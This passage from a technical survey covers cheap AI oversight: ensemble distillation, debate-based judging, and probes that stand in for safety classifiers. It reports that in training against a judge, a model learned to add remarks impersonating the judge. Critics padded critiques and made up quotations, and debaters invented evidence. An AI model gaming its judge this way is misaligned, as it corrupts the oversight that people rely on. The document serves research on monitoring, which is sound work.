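$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln \mathrm{Dir}(\pi_m \mid \alpha)$$

over many inputs. One run of the student then yields both the average and an estimate of the disagreement.

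The experiments used ensembles of 100 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table shows how well each system's uncertainty distinguished images like those it was trained on from images in LSUN, a dataset of photographs of rooms, buildings and other scenes. The uncertainty measure is mutual information where a system provides it and entropy otherwise.

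| System | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 0.913 | 0.756 |
| Full ensemble | 0.944 | 0.884 |
| Student of the average | 0.890 | 0.738 |
| Dirichlet student | 0.922 | 0.838 |
| Dirichlet student with extra images | 0.938 | 0.865 |

The student trained on the ensemble's average prediction did no better than an ordinary classifier, while the Dirichlet student recovered much of the ensemble's advantage. The extra images came from a different collection and needed no labels, only the ensemble's predictions. They helped because the ensemble's members mostly agree on their own training data, which leaves a student little disagreement to learn from. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a student trained without such extra data assigned low knowledge uncertainty to some regions far from its training data.

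The Dirichlet student also tended to give uncertainty estimates that were too high on unfamiliar images, probably because a Dirichlet distribution is a poor fit for how the predictions of real ensembles spread out. The ranking of inputs stayed largely intact, so the AUROC barely fell, but a developer would have to choose a new alarm threshold for the student instead of reusing the ensemble's.

### Many classes and many heads

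Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, could not get the Dirichlet objective to start converging on two larger problems, ImageNet with 1,000 classes and translation with 40,000 possible tokens. The objective contains the logarithm of every class's probability, and the many classes with almost no probability produce larger gradients than the few likely classes. The student therefore learns mainly the differences between tiny probabilities.

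Their repair first summarises the ensemble as a single "proxy" Dirichlet distribution. With $K$ classes and average probabilities $\hat\pi_k$, its parameters are

$$\beta_k = \hat\pi_k \beta_0 + 1, \qquad \beta_0 = \frac{K-1}{2\sum_{k} \hat\pi_k \left(\ln \hat\pi_k - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln \pi_{m,k}\right)}$$

The sum in the denominator measures disagreement, so an ensemble that disagrees more gets a smaller $\beta_0$ and a wider target. The student then minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta))$, which measures how far its distribution is from the proxy. The student's distribution comes first so that the likely classes dominate the gradient. Reversing the order would bring back the earlier problem.

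With this change the student trained well and reached 77.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.0 for the ensemble of ten networks and 75.9 for a single network. Its results on unfamiliar inputs were uneven. On ImageNet-O, which contains pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes, the ensemble's disagreement had an AUROC of 0.627, while the student's had only 0.532. The proxy distributions scored 0.629, so they had kept the necessary information but the student had failed to learn it.

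The translation test shows why disagreement is worth keeping and how much of it a student can lose. Ryabinin and colleagues gave French sentences to an ensemble built to translate English into German. The ensemble's total uncertainty was usually lower on the French than on the English, so using it to detect the French gave an AUROC of 0.250. Using the ensemble's disagreement gave 0.736, and using the student's gave 0.601. On English sentences with scrambled word order, the ensemble's disagreement and the student's did almost equally well, at 0.974 and 0.971.

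A student can also outperform its teacher. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) trained translation students to model the ensemble members' raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, with a Laplace distribution. These students detected unfamiliar inputs better than the full ensemble, by up to about 10 percent in AUROC. This is useful for a detector, but it also means that the students' uncertainty differed from the ensemble's.

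Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, avoided choosing a family of distributions. Hydra is a network with one shared body and a small output network, or head, for each ensemble member. If $h_m(x)$ is the prediction of head $m$ for input $x$, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_m \,\|\, h_m(x)\big)$$

The loss computes a divergence between each head and its own ensemble member, then averages these divergences, so each head has to match its own member. Training starts with one head that learns the ensemble's average prediction. The method then copies this head once for each remaining member and trains each copy on that member's predictions.

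Tran and colleagues measured fidelity directly, as the average gap between the student's mutual information and that of a 50-member ensemble. On rotated handwritten digits, the gap was 0.053 for Hydra and 0.294 for a Dirichlet student. On pictures of clothing, which neither student had trained on, the Dirichlet student had the smaller gap, at 0.164 against Hydra's 0.272. Its gap was also slightly smaller on versions of CIFAR-10, but those results varied so much over three runs that the order means little.

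Hydra has the closest design to a set of probes. It would be a set of probes if its body were the unmodified language model and its heads were linear. But in the experiments, training also changed the body, and each CIFAR-10 head was a complete block of the original network.

### Ensembles of language models

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) applied the Dirichlet student method to a language model, Mistral 7B. One teacher was Mistral run with 10 to 20 differently worded prompts. The student was another copy of Mistral with a Dirichlet output layer and LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model's fixed weights. It classified texts 11 to 36 times as fast as the teacher.

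When the student was trained on Amazon reviews, its knowledge uncertainty separated them from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.82. The teacher's AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, so the student can't have learned this from the teacher's disagreement. Nemani and colleagues attribute the gain to side effects of early stopping and of the Dirichlet form. That form also required every $\alpha_c$ to exceed 1. With two classes, this keeps the mutual information below about 0.19 nats, so the student could not represent an ensemble whose members were split between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01.

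The classification method in *Dist2ill* (Zhao, Tsang and colleagues, 2026) discards the ensemble's disagreement. Its teacher is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that learns a distribution over adapter weights instead of one fixed set. Each draw from that distribution acts as an ensemble member, and the student learns only the members' average prediction. Zhao and colleagues trained on elementary science questions and tested on other sets of exam questions, the last two at college level. The table gives the expected calibration error, where lower is better.

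| Test questions | Teacher, 10 draws | Ordinary ensemble | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.056 | 0.114 | 0.055 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.049 |
| Chemistry | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.137 |
| Physics | 0.128 | 0.268 | 0.157 |

The student stayed better calibrated than the ordinary ensemble and roughly matched its teacher, although the college-level results varied by several points between runs. In chemistry, the student answered 40 percent of questions correctly, against 50 percent for the ensemble. The comparison did not test whether the student can pick out the unfamiliar questions, and good calibration on average does not show that it can.

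*Dist2ill* also has a version for written answers, which learns from repeated samples from one model instead of an ensemble. A small network reads the final-layer hidden state at a marker after each candidate answer and predicts how often the model would give that answer. This network is close to a probe, but its training also fine-tunes the language model, so the hidden states differ from the original model's.

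Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, kept the disagreement and also shrank the model. They treat each member's raw score as

$$f_m(x) = \mu(x) + \Phi(x)^{\top} z_m$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the ensemble's average score, $\Phi(x)$ is a list of factors that describe how members differ on input $x$, and $z_m$ is a list of random numbers specific to member $m$. The student network computes $\mu$ and $\Phi$. Drawing new values of $z$ then creates as many artificial members as needed, and where $\Phi(x)$ is close to zero they all agree.

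The language experiments distilled four fine-tuned RoBERTa models into the smaller DistilRoBERTa. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, distillation lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 67.1 percent but improved calibration error from 0.177 to 0.097. The student was worse calibrated than the ensemble on the other two tasks, but better calibrated than a Hydra-style student on all three. All three tasks used familiar kinds of text. The only test with a shift in the data used images with swapped labels, and it measured how quickly the network could relearn them. It is therefore unknown how this student's disagreement behaves on unfamiliar text.

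Another weakness of all these teachers is that their members start from the same pretrained model, which can reduce how much they disagree. In experiments on small models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members sharing the first half of their training showed about 63 percent less disagreement than independent models. When training continued from a late checkpoint, training only adapters cut disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with training all the weights. These experiments measured next-token prediction, so the reduction may differ for classification. Whatever its size, a student that accurately matches such an ensemble would reproduce it.

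Most of these students are a long way from a probe on frozen activations, as the last column shows.

| Student | What it learns | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Malinin and colleagues | Dirichlet distribution | A whole network |
| Ryabinin and colleagues | Proxy Dirichlet distribution | A whole network |
| Tran and colleagues | Each member's prediction | A shared body and one head per member |
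| Nemani and colleagues | Dirichlet distribution | Adapters and the output layer |
| Zhao and colleagues, classification | Average prediction | The language model |
| Zhao and colleagues, written answers | Shares of sampled answers | The language model and a small head |
| Park and colleagues | Average and random factors | Adapters in a smaller language model |

Unlike a probe, a retrained student must either replace the monitored model, which changes the system's behaviour, or run beside it, which adds at least one model run per input.

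### Probes trained on disagreement

Few studies train a small head on frozen hidden states to predict disagreement between models, and none seems to use a full ensemble or a panel of judges as the teacher. The closest is *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024), which uses a much larger model as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model is uncertain about the next token and the large one is confident, the small model's uncertainty probably comes from missing knowledge; if both are uncertain, the text itself is probably unpredictable. Linear probes on the small model's frozen states accurately predicted when the larger model would be more confident, and probes trained on one kind of text also worked on others.

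This is encouraging because there was reason to expect failure. Disagreement among other models, unlike semantic entropy, is not a property of the monitored model, so there is no obvious reason for the model to represent it. The result from Ahdritz and colleagues suggests that hidden states still contain information about which gaps in knowledge another model could fill, but it does not show that a probe can match an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained a linear probe in the same way and compared how well the probe and ensemble disagreement predicted where a model's predictions fell short of a stronger reference model's. Ensemble disagreement did better on the larger public models.

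Research on judge models addresses related problems. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tests whether linear probes can predict that a judge will change its verdict when the two answers it compares swap places. The probes read the judge's hidden states before it gives a verdict. They beat the baseline on one benchmark and transferred to another without further training. Labelling a flip requires a second run of the judge but no answer key, so these count as distilled probes, though they predict one judge's disagreement with itself rather than an ensemble's. The probes in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) also estimate how far to trust a judge, but they need correct verdicts as labels.

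Another option is to reduce the compute that the ensemble itself needs. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) attaches several adapters to one frozen model and scores each text with all of them in a single batched pass, so it computes the disagreement directly and needs no student. This saves compute because the adapters share the pretrained model, but that sharing also makes such ensembles less diverse.

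The missing experiment would be simple. Researchers would run several independently trained language models over a large body of text, record the models' mutual information, and fit a linear probe on the monitored model's hidden states to predict it. The choice of text would matter most. Text familiar to every member of the ensemble would give the probe almost no disagreement to learn from, as the toy experiment of Malinin and colleagues showed, so the training set would need to include text on which the members differ.

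## Compressing a debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and can respond to each other's points before a judge decides, whereas the members of an ensemble never see each other's outputs. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. The judge is deliberately weaker than the debaters because the method is meant for answers the judge cannot check on its own.

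A weak judge may still reach the right verdict because the debaters can narrow the dispute. In one procedure from *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), one debater lays out a computation step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. Debate also relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found some support for this, since models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs.

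### Cooperative debate

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a method in which models revise their answers after reading one another's. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested the standard version in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. Three models answer a question and give their reasons. Each then reads the other two answers and may change its own. After two rounds of this, the majority answer wins. There is no judge and no model has to defend a side, so the method is meant to improve answers rather than to check a model that may be wrong or dishonest.

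Debate between models does not always improve their answers. Wynn and colleagues found that it lowered the accuracy of the majority vote on common-sense questions in all ten groups of models they tried, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. On school maths problems, six of the ten groups improved. Models often gave up a correct answer after reading a wrong one.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little gain from debate. It represents a model's belief as a count for each possible answer, and the model adds the answers it reads to these counts. Suppose the counts are 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so the model is right 60 percent of the time. If it reads answers from two equally accurate models, 1.2 of them are right on average, and the right answer's share becomes (6 + 1.2) / (10 + 2), which is still 60 percent. Debate can therefore change individual answers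 without changing average accuracy. This result assumes that models count answers without checking the reasoning behind them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theory with different assumptions, under which discussion can beat the initial vote.

### When debate helps a judge

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, tested competitive and consensus-seeking debate on finding errors in other models' answers. Across their six pairs of models, a judge that always sided with the right model when the two disagreed would have reduced errors by 18 to 77 percent. But on four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge often believed them. Models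 that sought consensus dropped useful disagreements. Only a third protocol, which asked debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, beat the better single model on average. One of the debating models also served as the judge, so the study did not test a weak judge overseeing stronger models.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested that in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge labelled it right or wrong. The baseline was *consultancy*, in which the solver argues for its solution without a critic. The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

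| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

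Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful ones also had the most capable models. The gain also depends on the prompt, and a simpler one cut it to 7.3 points in the first row.

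Where debate helped, it mainly kept judges from accepting wrong solutions. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and leaving out the rebuttals changed only 1 to 6 percent of verdicts. A developer who needs labels for a probe could therefore start with a single critique instead of a full debate, and the labels would take less compute to produce.

*VeRA* (2026) compared a debate system with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. Of the answers each system accepted, 55.1 percent were correct with the single judge and 92.5 percent with debate. Debate used up to 25 model calls per candidate, while the judge used one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. Debate also rejected an average of 21 of the 58 correct answers. A probe trained on the debate's verdicts that copied them perfectly would also reject more than a third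 of correct answers.

Verdicts can also get worse when models train against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with rewards from a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the model learned to add remarks to its solutions that impersonated the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a critic trained alongside the model, the judge remained able to tell them apart for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

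The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. A probe trained on verdicts from those debates would have learned to reject nearly everything. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic made up quotations, and adding a round of rebuttal helped. Rebuttals may therefore matter more during training than in the one-off labelling that Elasky and colleagues studied.

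### Three kinds of compression

Researchers have made debate cheaper in three ways, but none of them trains a model to predict a judge's verdict.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a debate is worthwhile | One model's answer or token probabilities | Debate or no debate | Correct answers, or none |
| Training a verifier on debates | Transcripts during training, a question in use | An answer | Correct answers |
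| Looking for opposing signals inside one model | Hidden states from one run | The model's own true-or-false decision | None |

### Predicting whether a debate is worthwhile

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) compared a single model's answers with the results of debates on six sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, debate corrected 19.1 percent of the answers and changed 14.0 percent from right to wrong. This raised accuracy from 71.3 to 76.4 percent but used more than five times as many tokens. A perfect rule would choose debate only for the 19.1 percent it corrects and reach 90.4 percent accuracy, so skipping the right debates could improve accuracy as well as save money.

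Their system, iMAD, asks one model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, and state its confidence in each side. A program then extracts 41 features from the question and the response, such as hedging words, readability, and noun and verb counts. A small neural network turns these into a score, and a low score triggers a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the network on two data sets and tested it on six others. Compared with five other methods, iMAD used up to 92 percent fewer tokens and raised accuracy by up to 13.5 percent. iMAD uses only text, so it also works for customers without access to hidden states.

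The network's training labels record whether the first answer was correct, not whether a debate would have corrected it. On medical questions, debate fixed only about half of the wrong answers. The labels don't distinguish these from the rest, and the system relies on a specially designed loss function to focus on errors that a debate could fix. Labels that recorded the outcome of each debate would suit this purpose better, but they would require a debate for every training question.

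A simpler trigger is the model's confidence. Fan and colleagues found that stated confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning*, used token probabilities instead, in a cooperative debate. They measure how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token and how unlikely its chosen tokens were. A model leaves the debate after its first answer if its uncertainty is at most

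$$\theta = \alpha \log |V|$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary and $\alpha$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The logarithm is there because a model with more tokens to choose from can have higher entropy: the maximum is 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. The full method used up to 40 percent fewer tokens than other debate methods, partly because it also shortens what the remaining models read in later rounds.

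Both triggers tend to skip debates on confident wrong answers. Fan and colleagues accept this because debate seldom corrects such answers. That is reasonable if the goal is to answer more questions correctly, but an overseer would especially want to check confident wrong answers.

### Training a verifier on debates

Debate transcripts can also serve as training data. In *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model debate two-choice questions about stories and graduate-level science. They then fine-tuned smaller models, called verifiers, on the transcripts and the correct answers. After training, a verifier answers questions directly.

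On the story questions, honest transcripts raised the average probability that gpt-oss-20b gave to the correct answer from 0.52, about chance, to 0.78. The verifier could not see the story when it answered, so much of the gain may come from facts about the story in the transcripts rather than from better judgement.

Wang and colleagues also tested a dishonest debater that defended the correct answer but included misleading arguments about a related question not used in training. On the science questions, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the main task still rose, from 57.4 to 66.3 percent, while its accuracy on the related questions fell from 62.4 to 49.5 percent. The averages did not always show the damage, and an audit with reworded questions found more of it.

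Unlike a distilled probe, these verifiers are trained on the correct answers, so a transcript has the right label even when the judge was wrong. Each verifier is also a full language model with 8 to 20 billion parameters, which takes far more compute to run than a probe.

### Latent Debate

*Latent Debate* (Chen, Yin and Toni, 2025) looks for signs of disagreement inside a single run of one model. The debate is a metaphor, and its "arguments" are hidden states, not written text. Some of these states point towards "True" and others towards "False".

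The model reads a claim, such as "Zhangzhou is in China", and then a short prompt asking whether it is true or false. The method takes the hidden states of the last five or six tokens at every layer except the final one and applies the model's *unembedding matrix* to them. This matrix normally converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applied to an earlier hidden state, it shows which tokens the model would favour if its computation stopped there, a technique known as the logit lens. Chen, Yin and Toni keep only the scores for "True" and "False" and convert them into a number between −1 (false) and 1 (true). They multiply this number by a weight for how much the meaning of the text changes when that token is removed. The result is the argument's initial strength, $\tau$.

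The arguments form a graph. In each layer, every token's argument influences the one to its right, and the last token's argument also influences the last token's argument in the layer above. A link counts as support if the two arguments have the same sign and as an attack if they differ. The method works through the graph from left to right and from bottom to top, and gives each argument a final strength $s$:

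$$E = \sum_{j} s_j, \qquad s = \tanh(E) + \tau\,\bigl(1 - \tanh|E|\bigr)$$

Here $E$ is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments that feed into this one, and $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With no incoming arguments, $E$ is 0 and $s$ equals $\tau$. Suppose an argument starts at 0.4, mildly in favour of "True", and receives −0.3 from its left neighbour and −0.6 from the layer below. Then $E = -0.9$ and

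$$s = -0.72 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.72) \approx -0.60$$

so the argument now favours "False". The sign of the last argument in the highest layer used is the method's verdict. Nothing in this procedure needs training.

Chen, Yin and Toni measured how often this verdict matched the model's own answer, on six sets of 500 claims. The table gives the average agreement in percent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
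|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of all the hidden states | 80.0 | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Latent Debate | 83.6 | 92.4 | 96.6 |
| The last hidden state alone | 87.0 | 97.2 | 95.4 |

The paper's headline figure of 97 percent comes from the 96.6 percent agreement on Llama-2-13B. On the other two models, reading a single late hidden state without the graph gave better agreement. This is unsurprising, because that state is only one layer away from the model's output. Chen, Yin and Toni acknowledge that the graph has no significant advantage in agreement over simpler methods, but they value it because it shows where in the model the opposing signals appear.

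The target in this comparison is the model's own decision, made without a second model to challenge the claim or a judge to weigh the evidence. A critic in a real debate might expose a falsehood that the model believes, so the high agreement is not evidence that a probe could predict its verdict.

The disagreement inside the model is more useful for oversight. Chen, Yin and Toni divided the layers into lower, middle and upper thirds and computed five features for each, including the number of attacks and the variance of the strengths. They used labelled examples to train a classifier, built from small decision trees, to predict whether the model's answer was wrong. The most informative feature was the variance of the initial strengths, especially in the middle layers, where more disagreement went with more false answers. These strengths come directly from the logit lens, before any argument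 influences another, so this signal does not depend on the graph either.

The classifier's average AUROC was 0.82, the same as SAPLMA's, an existing probe that uses a small neural network to read the last layer. But the classifier transferred better. After training on common-sense claims, it averaged 0.75 on the other five data sets, compared with 0.69 for SAPLMA. Both were trained on whether the answers were true, so neither is a distilled probe.

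Another of their experiments shows that fidelity can rise while accuracy falls. They replaced the logit lens with a *tuned lens*, which is trained to make each layer's reading resemble the model's final output. On three data sets, average agreement with the model's decision rose from 86.6 to 93.2 percent, but the AUROC for detecting false answers fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The middle layers' disagreement with the output had helped to reveal errors, and the training may have removed it.

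### An experiment on judges' verdicts

No published study appears to have trained an activation probe to reproduce a debate judge's verdict. The closest work probes judges that evaluate answers without a debate. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of 50 judge models. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, the probes matched human preferences with an accuracy of 0.756, against 0.626 for the judges' stated verdicts. On JudgeBench, a harder test, the probes were barely better, at 0.548 against 0.516. These results show that a judge's hidden states can contain more information than its verdict. But probing a debate judge would still require running the debate, so a cheap monitor would need to read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer instead.

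The experiment could use the programming problems and the larger Qwen pairing from Elasky and colleagues, because debate helped there. Tests can also establish which programs are correct, and researchers can read the hidden states of an open model. The solver would write a program for each problem, and the researchers would store its hidden states at the end of the program, before any debate. They would then record the judge's verdict after a debate, its verdict on the program alone, and the test result. Running the judge several times per program would give soft labels and show how noisy its verdicts are.

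The researchers would train three probes of the same design on the same hidden states. One would predict the verdict after debate, another the verdict without debate, and the third the test result. On new problems, the researchers would measure how often each probe matched the debate verdict and how often it was right.

The comparison should focus on programs for which the debate changed the judge's mind. On the rest, the two verdicts are the same, so a probe could score well without having learned anything from the debate. If the debate-trained probe predicts the changed verdicts no better than the probe trained without debate, it has gained nothing from the debates. The probe trained on test results helps check whether the debate-trained probe is only detecting correct programs. Such a probe would match many of the changed verdicts without imitating the debate, because successful debates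 mostly move the judge towards the truth. Researchers can test for imitation by looking at cases in which the debate misled the judge, since only a probe that had copied the debate should tend to make the same mistakes.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) comes close to this design. It trained probes to predict a model's verdicts about programs and whether the programs were correct, and tested them on new benchmarks and programming languages. But it trained the verdict probes only on programs where the model's verdict matched the truth. A study of debate would have to keep the judge's mistakes in the training data.

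It would also need more data. If debate changed one verdict in ten, the 976 programming problems in the original study would yield only about 100 changed verdicts, and some of those would be needed for training. Even with all 100 in the test set, the margin of error on a probe's accuracy would be about ten percentage points either way. Using several programs per problem would help, as long as no problem had programs in both the training and test sets.

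## Training a probe to stand in for a large safety classifier

Several groups have trained probes to do the work of a safety classifier, the separate model that screens conversations for prohibited material, though nobody seems to have trained a probe on a debate judge's verdicts. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that combines such a safety probe with a dedicated classifier and adds about 1 percent to the computation used by the model it protects.

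The classifier gives each conversation a single label, whereas the probe scores every token. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), conversations about biological and chemical weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so each training example had about 3,000 sets of hidden states but only one yes-or-no label. The label does not show which tokens were harmful, and most tokens in a harmful conversation are harmless.

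### Turning token scores into one verdict

Combining the token scores into one number is called pooling, and the choice of rule matters a lot. Suppose a probe gives nearly every token in a 1,000-token conversation a score of −4 before the sigmoid, which means a probability of about 2 percent. In one conversation, a harmful passage of 20 tokens scores 6, or 99.8 percent. In another, a single alarming word in a harmless sentence scores 6. The common rules then give these results:

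| Pooling rule | Harmful passage of 20 tokens | One stray word |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −3.8 | −4.0 |
| Highest token | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Softmax-weighted average | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Highest average over 16 neighbouring tokens | 6.0 | −3.4 |

The harmful passage barely raises the mean, and the maximum is about the same for that passage as for the stray word. The softmax-weighted average multiplies each score $z_t$ by a weight proportional to $e^{z_t}$, so one high score among a thousand low ones still dominates the result. Only the average over neighbouring tokens separates the two conversations by a wide margin.

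Two other probes are common. An attention probe also takes a weighted average, but it learns a second set of weights that set how much each token counts. A last-token probe uses only the final token's activations, so it relies on the model having carried the relevant information forward to that position.

### Anthropic's 2025 study

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to use less computation when recognising prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. Their monitors take only the prompt as input. Prompts make up most of the text a model processes, and a classifier given the same text as the main model can reuse that model's computation.

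The training set had about 70,000 prompts, half of them harmful. Claude 3.5 models generated all of them, following written rules about permitted and prohibited content. The labels came from this process rather than from a classifier's verdicts, so the probes are not strictly distilled.

The *mean probe* averages the hidden states of all $T$ tokens and applies the usual linear formula:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t + b\right)$$

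The *moving-average probe* trains in the same way, but in use it scores each token separately and keeps a running average:

$$s_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad m_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0$$

The final score is the highest value that the running average $m_t$ reaches. One token with a score of 1 among zeros lifts the average to 0.5, two in a row lift it to 0.75, and four in a row lift it to 0.94. The probe therefore responds to a short harmful passage no matter how long the rest of the prompt is.

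The *suffix probe* adds a question after the prompt, asking whether the text contains dangerous biological information, and reads the hidden state of the last token:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_T + b)$$

Like Tillman and Mossing's prompted probing, this takes extra computation, but the question encourages the model to gather the relevant information in one place.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried something between a probe and a full classifier. They copied the main model's last layer and trained the copy to complete the same question with "harmful" or "not". The original layer still produced ordinary answers, and both layers shared all the computation below them.

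They compared these methods with dedicated classifiers of several sizes. Ordinary AUROC is a poor measure here because false-positive rates below 10 percent fill only a tenth of its axis. They put the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.1 instead. Scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1, this measure is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-3}^{-1} \mathrm{TPR}(10^{u})\, du$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}(x)$ is the share of harmful prompts caught when a share $x$ of harmless ones raise an alarm. Rates between 0.1 and 1 percent now count as much as rates between 1 and 10 percent. Guessing scores only about 0.02 on this scale, so a value of 0.7 is much better than it would be for an ordinary AUROC.

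| Method | Assumed cost, % of main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1 | Below a dedicated classifier costing 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25 | Similar to a classifier costing 25% |

Anthropic does not disclose the design of its models, so the compute figures in the table are illustrative. The 0.1 percent for a probe is probably too high. In the earlier calculation for Gemma 3 27B, even a probe on every layer needs less than 0.001 percent of the model's own computation.

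The probes in the first two rows learn their weights in the same way, so the whole difference between them comes from pooling, which is how each probe combines its scores. The mean probe did worse than the smallest classifier in the study, but with the other pooling method the probe beat a classifier that uses more than three times as much compute as the smallest one.

Retraining up to 16 of the model's last layers gave no clear improvement over retraining only the last one. The retrained-layer classifiers also had a surprisingly high loss on prompts like those in the training set, about the same as much smaller classifiers that did far worse on the test. A developer choosing a monitor by that loss would have rejected one of the best options. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model's representations generalize better to unfamiliar prompts, which is a good reason to compare monitors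 on data unlike the training set.

Many of the harmless prompts in the test set look harmful, so false alarms should be rarer in normal use. Testers had written about 2,500 of the harmful prompts to get past other safeguards, but the test was lenient in that nobody had written any to get past these probes. Each small dedicated classifier had trained on an amount of data proportional to its size, so the small classifiers might have done better with more data or with distillation from a larger classifier.

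### Pooling in other experiments

No single pooling rule works best for every task. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, softmax and mean probes were best at recognising high-stakes conversations, while the last-token probe was consistently poor. They suggest that rules using every token have an advantage because whether a situation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. However, Tillman and Mossing found that averaging the hidden states was substantially worse than reading the last one for their moderation and fact-checking tasks.

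The best rule can also change when the monitor has to run while the model is still writing. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested four probes on responses from Qwen2.5-32B and compared them with Qwen3Guard, a dedicated text classifier with 4 billion parameters. They trained the probes on an existing set of labelled responses. The last two columns show the results when the monitor checked each response as it grew.

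| Monitor | AUROC, complete responses | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.982 | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Last-token probe | 0.972 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Rolling-average probe | 0.971 | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.965 | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 94.8% | 5.8% |

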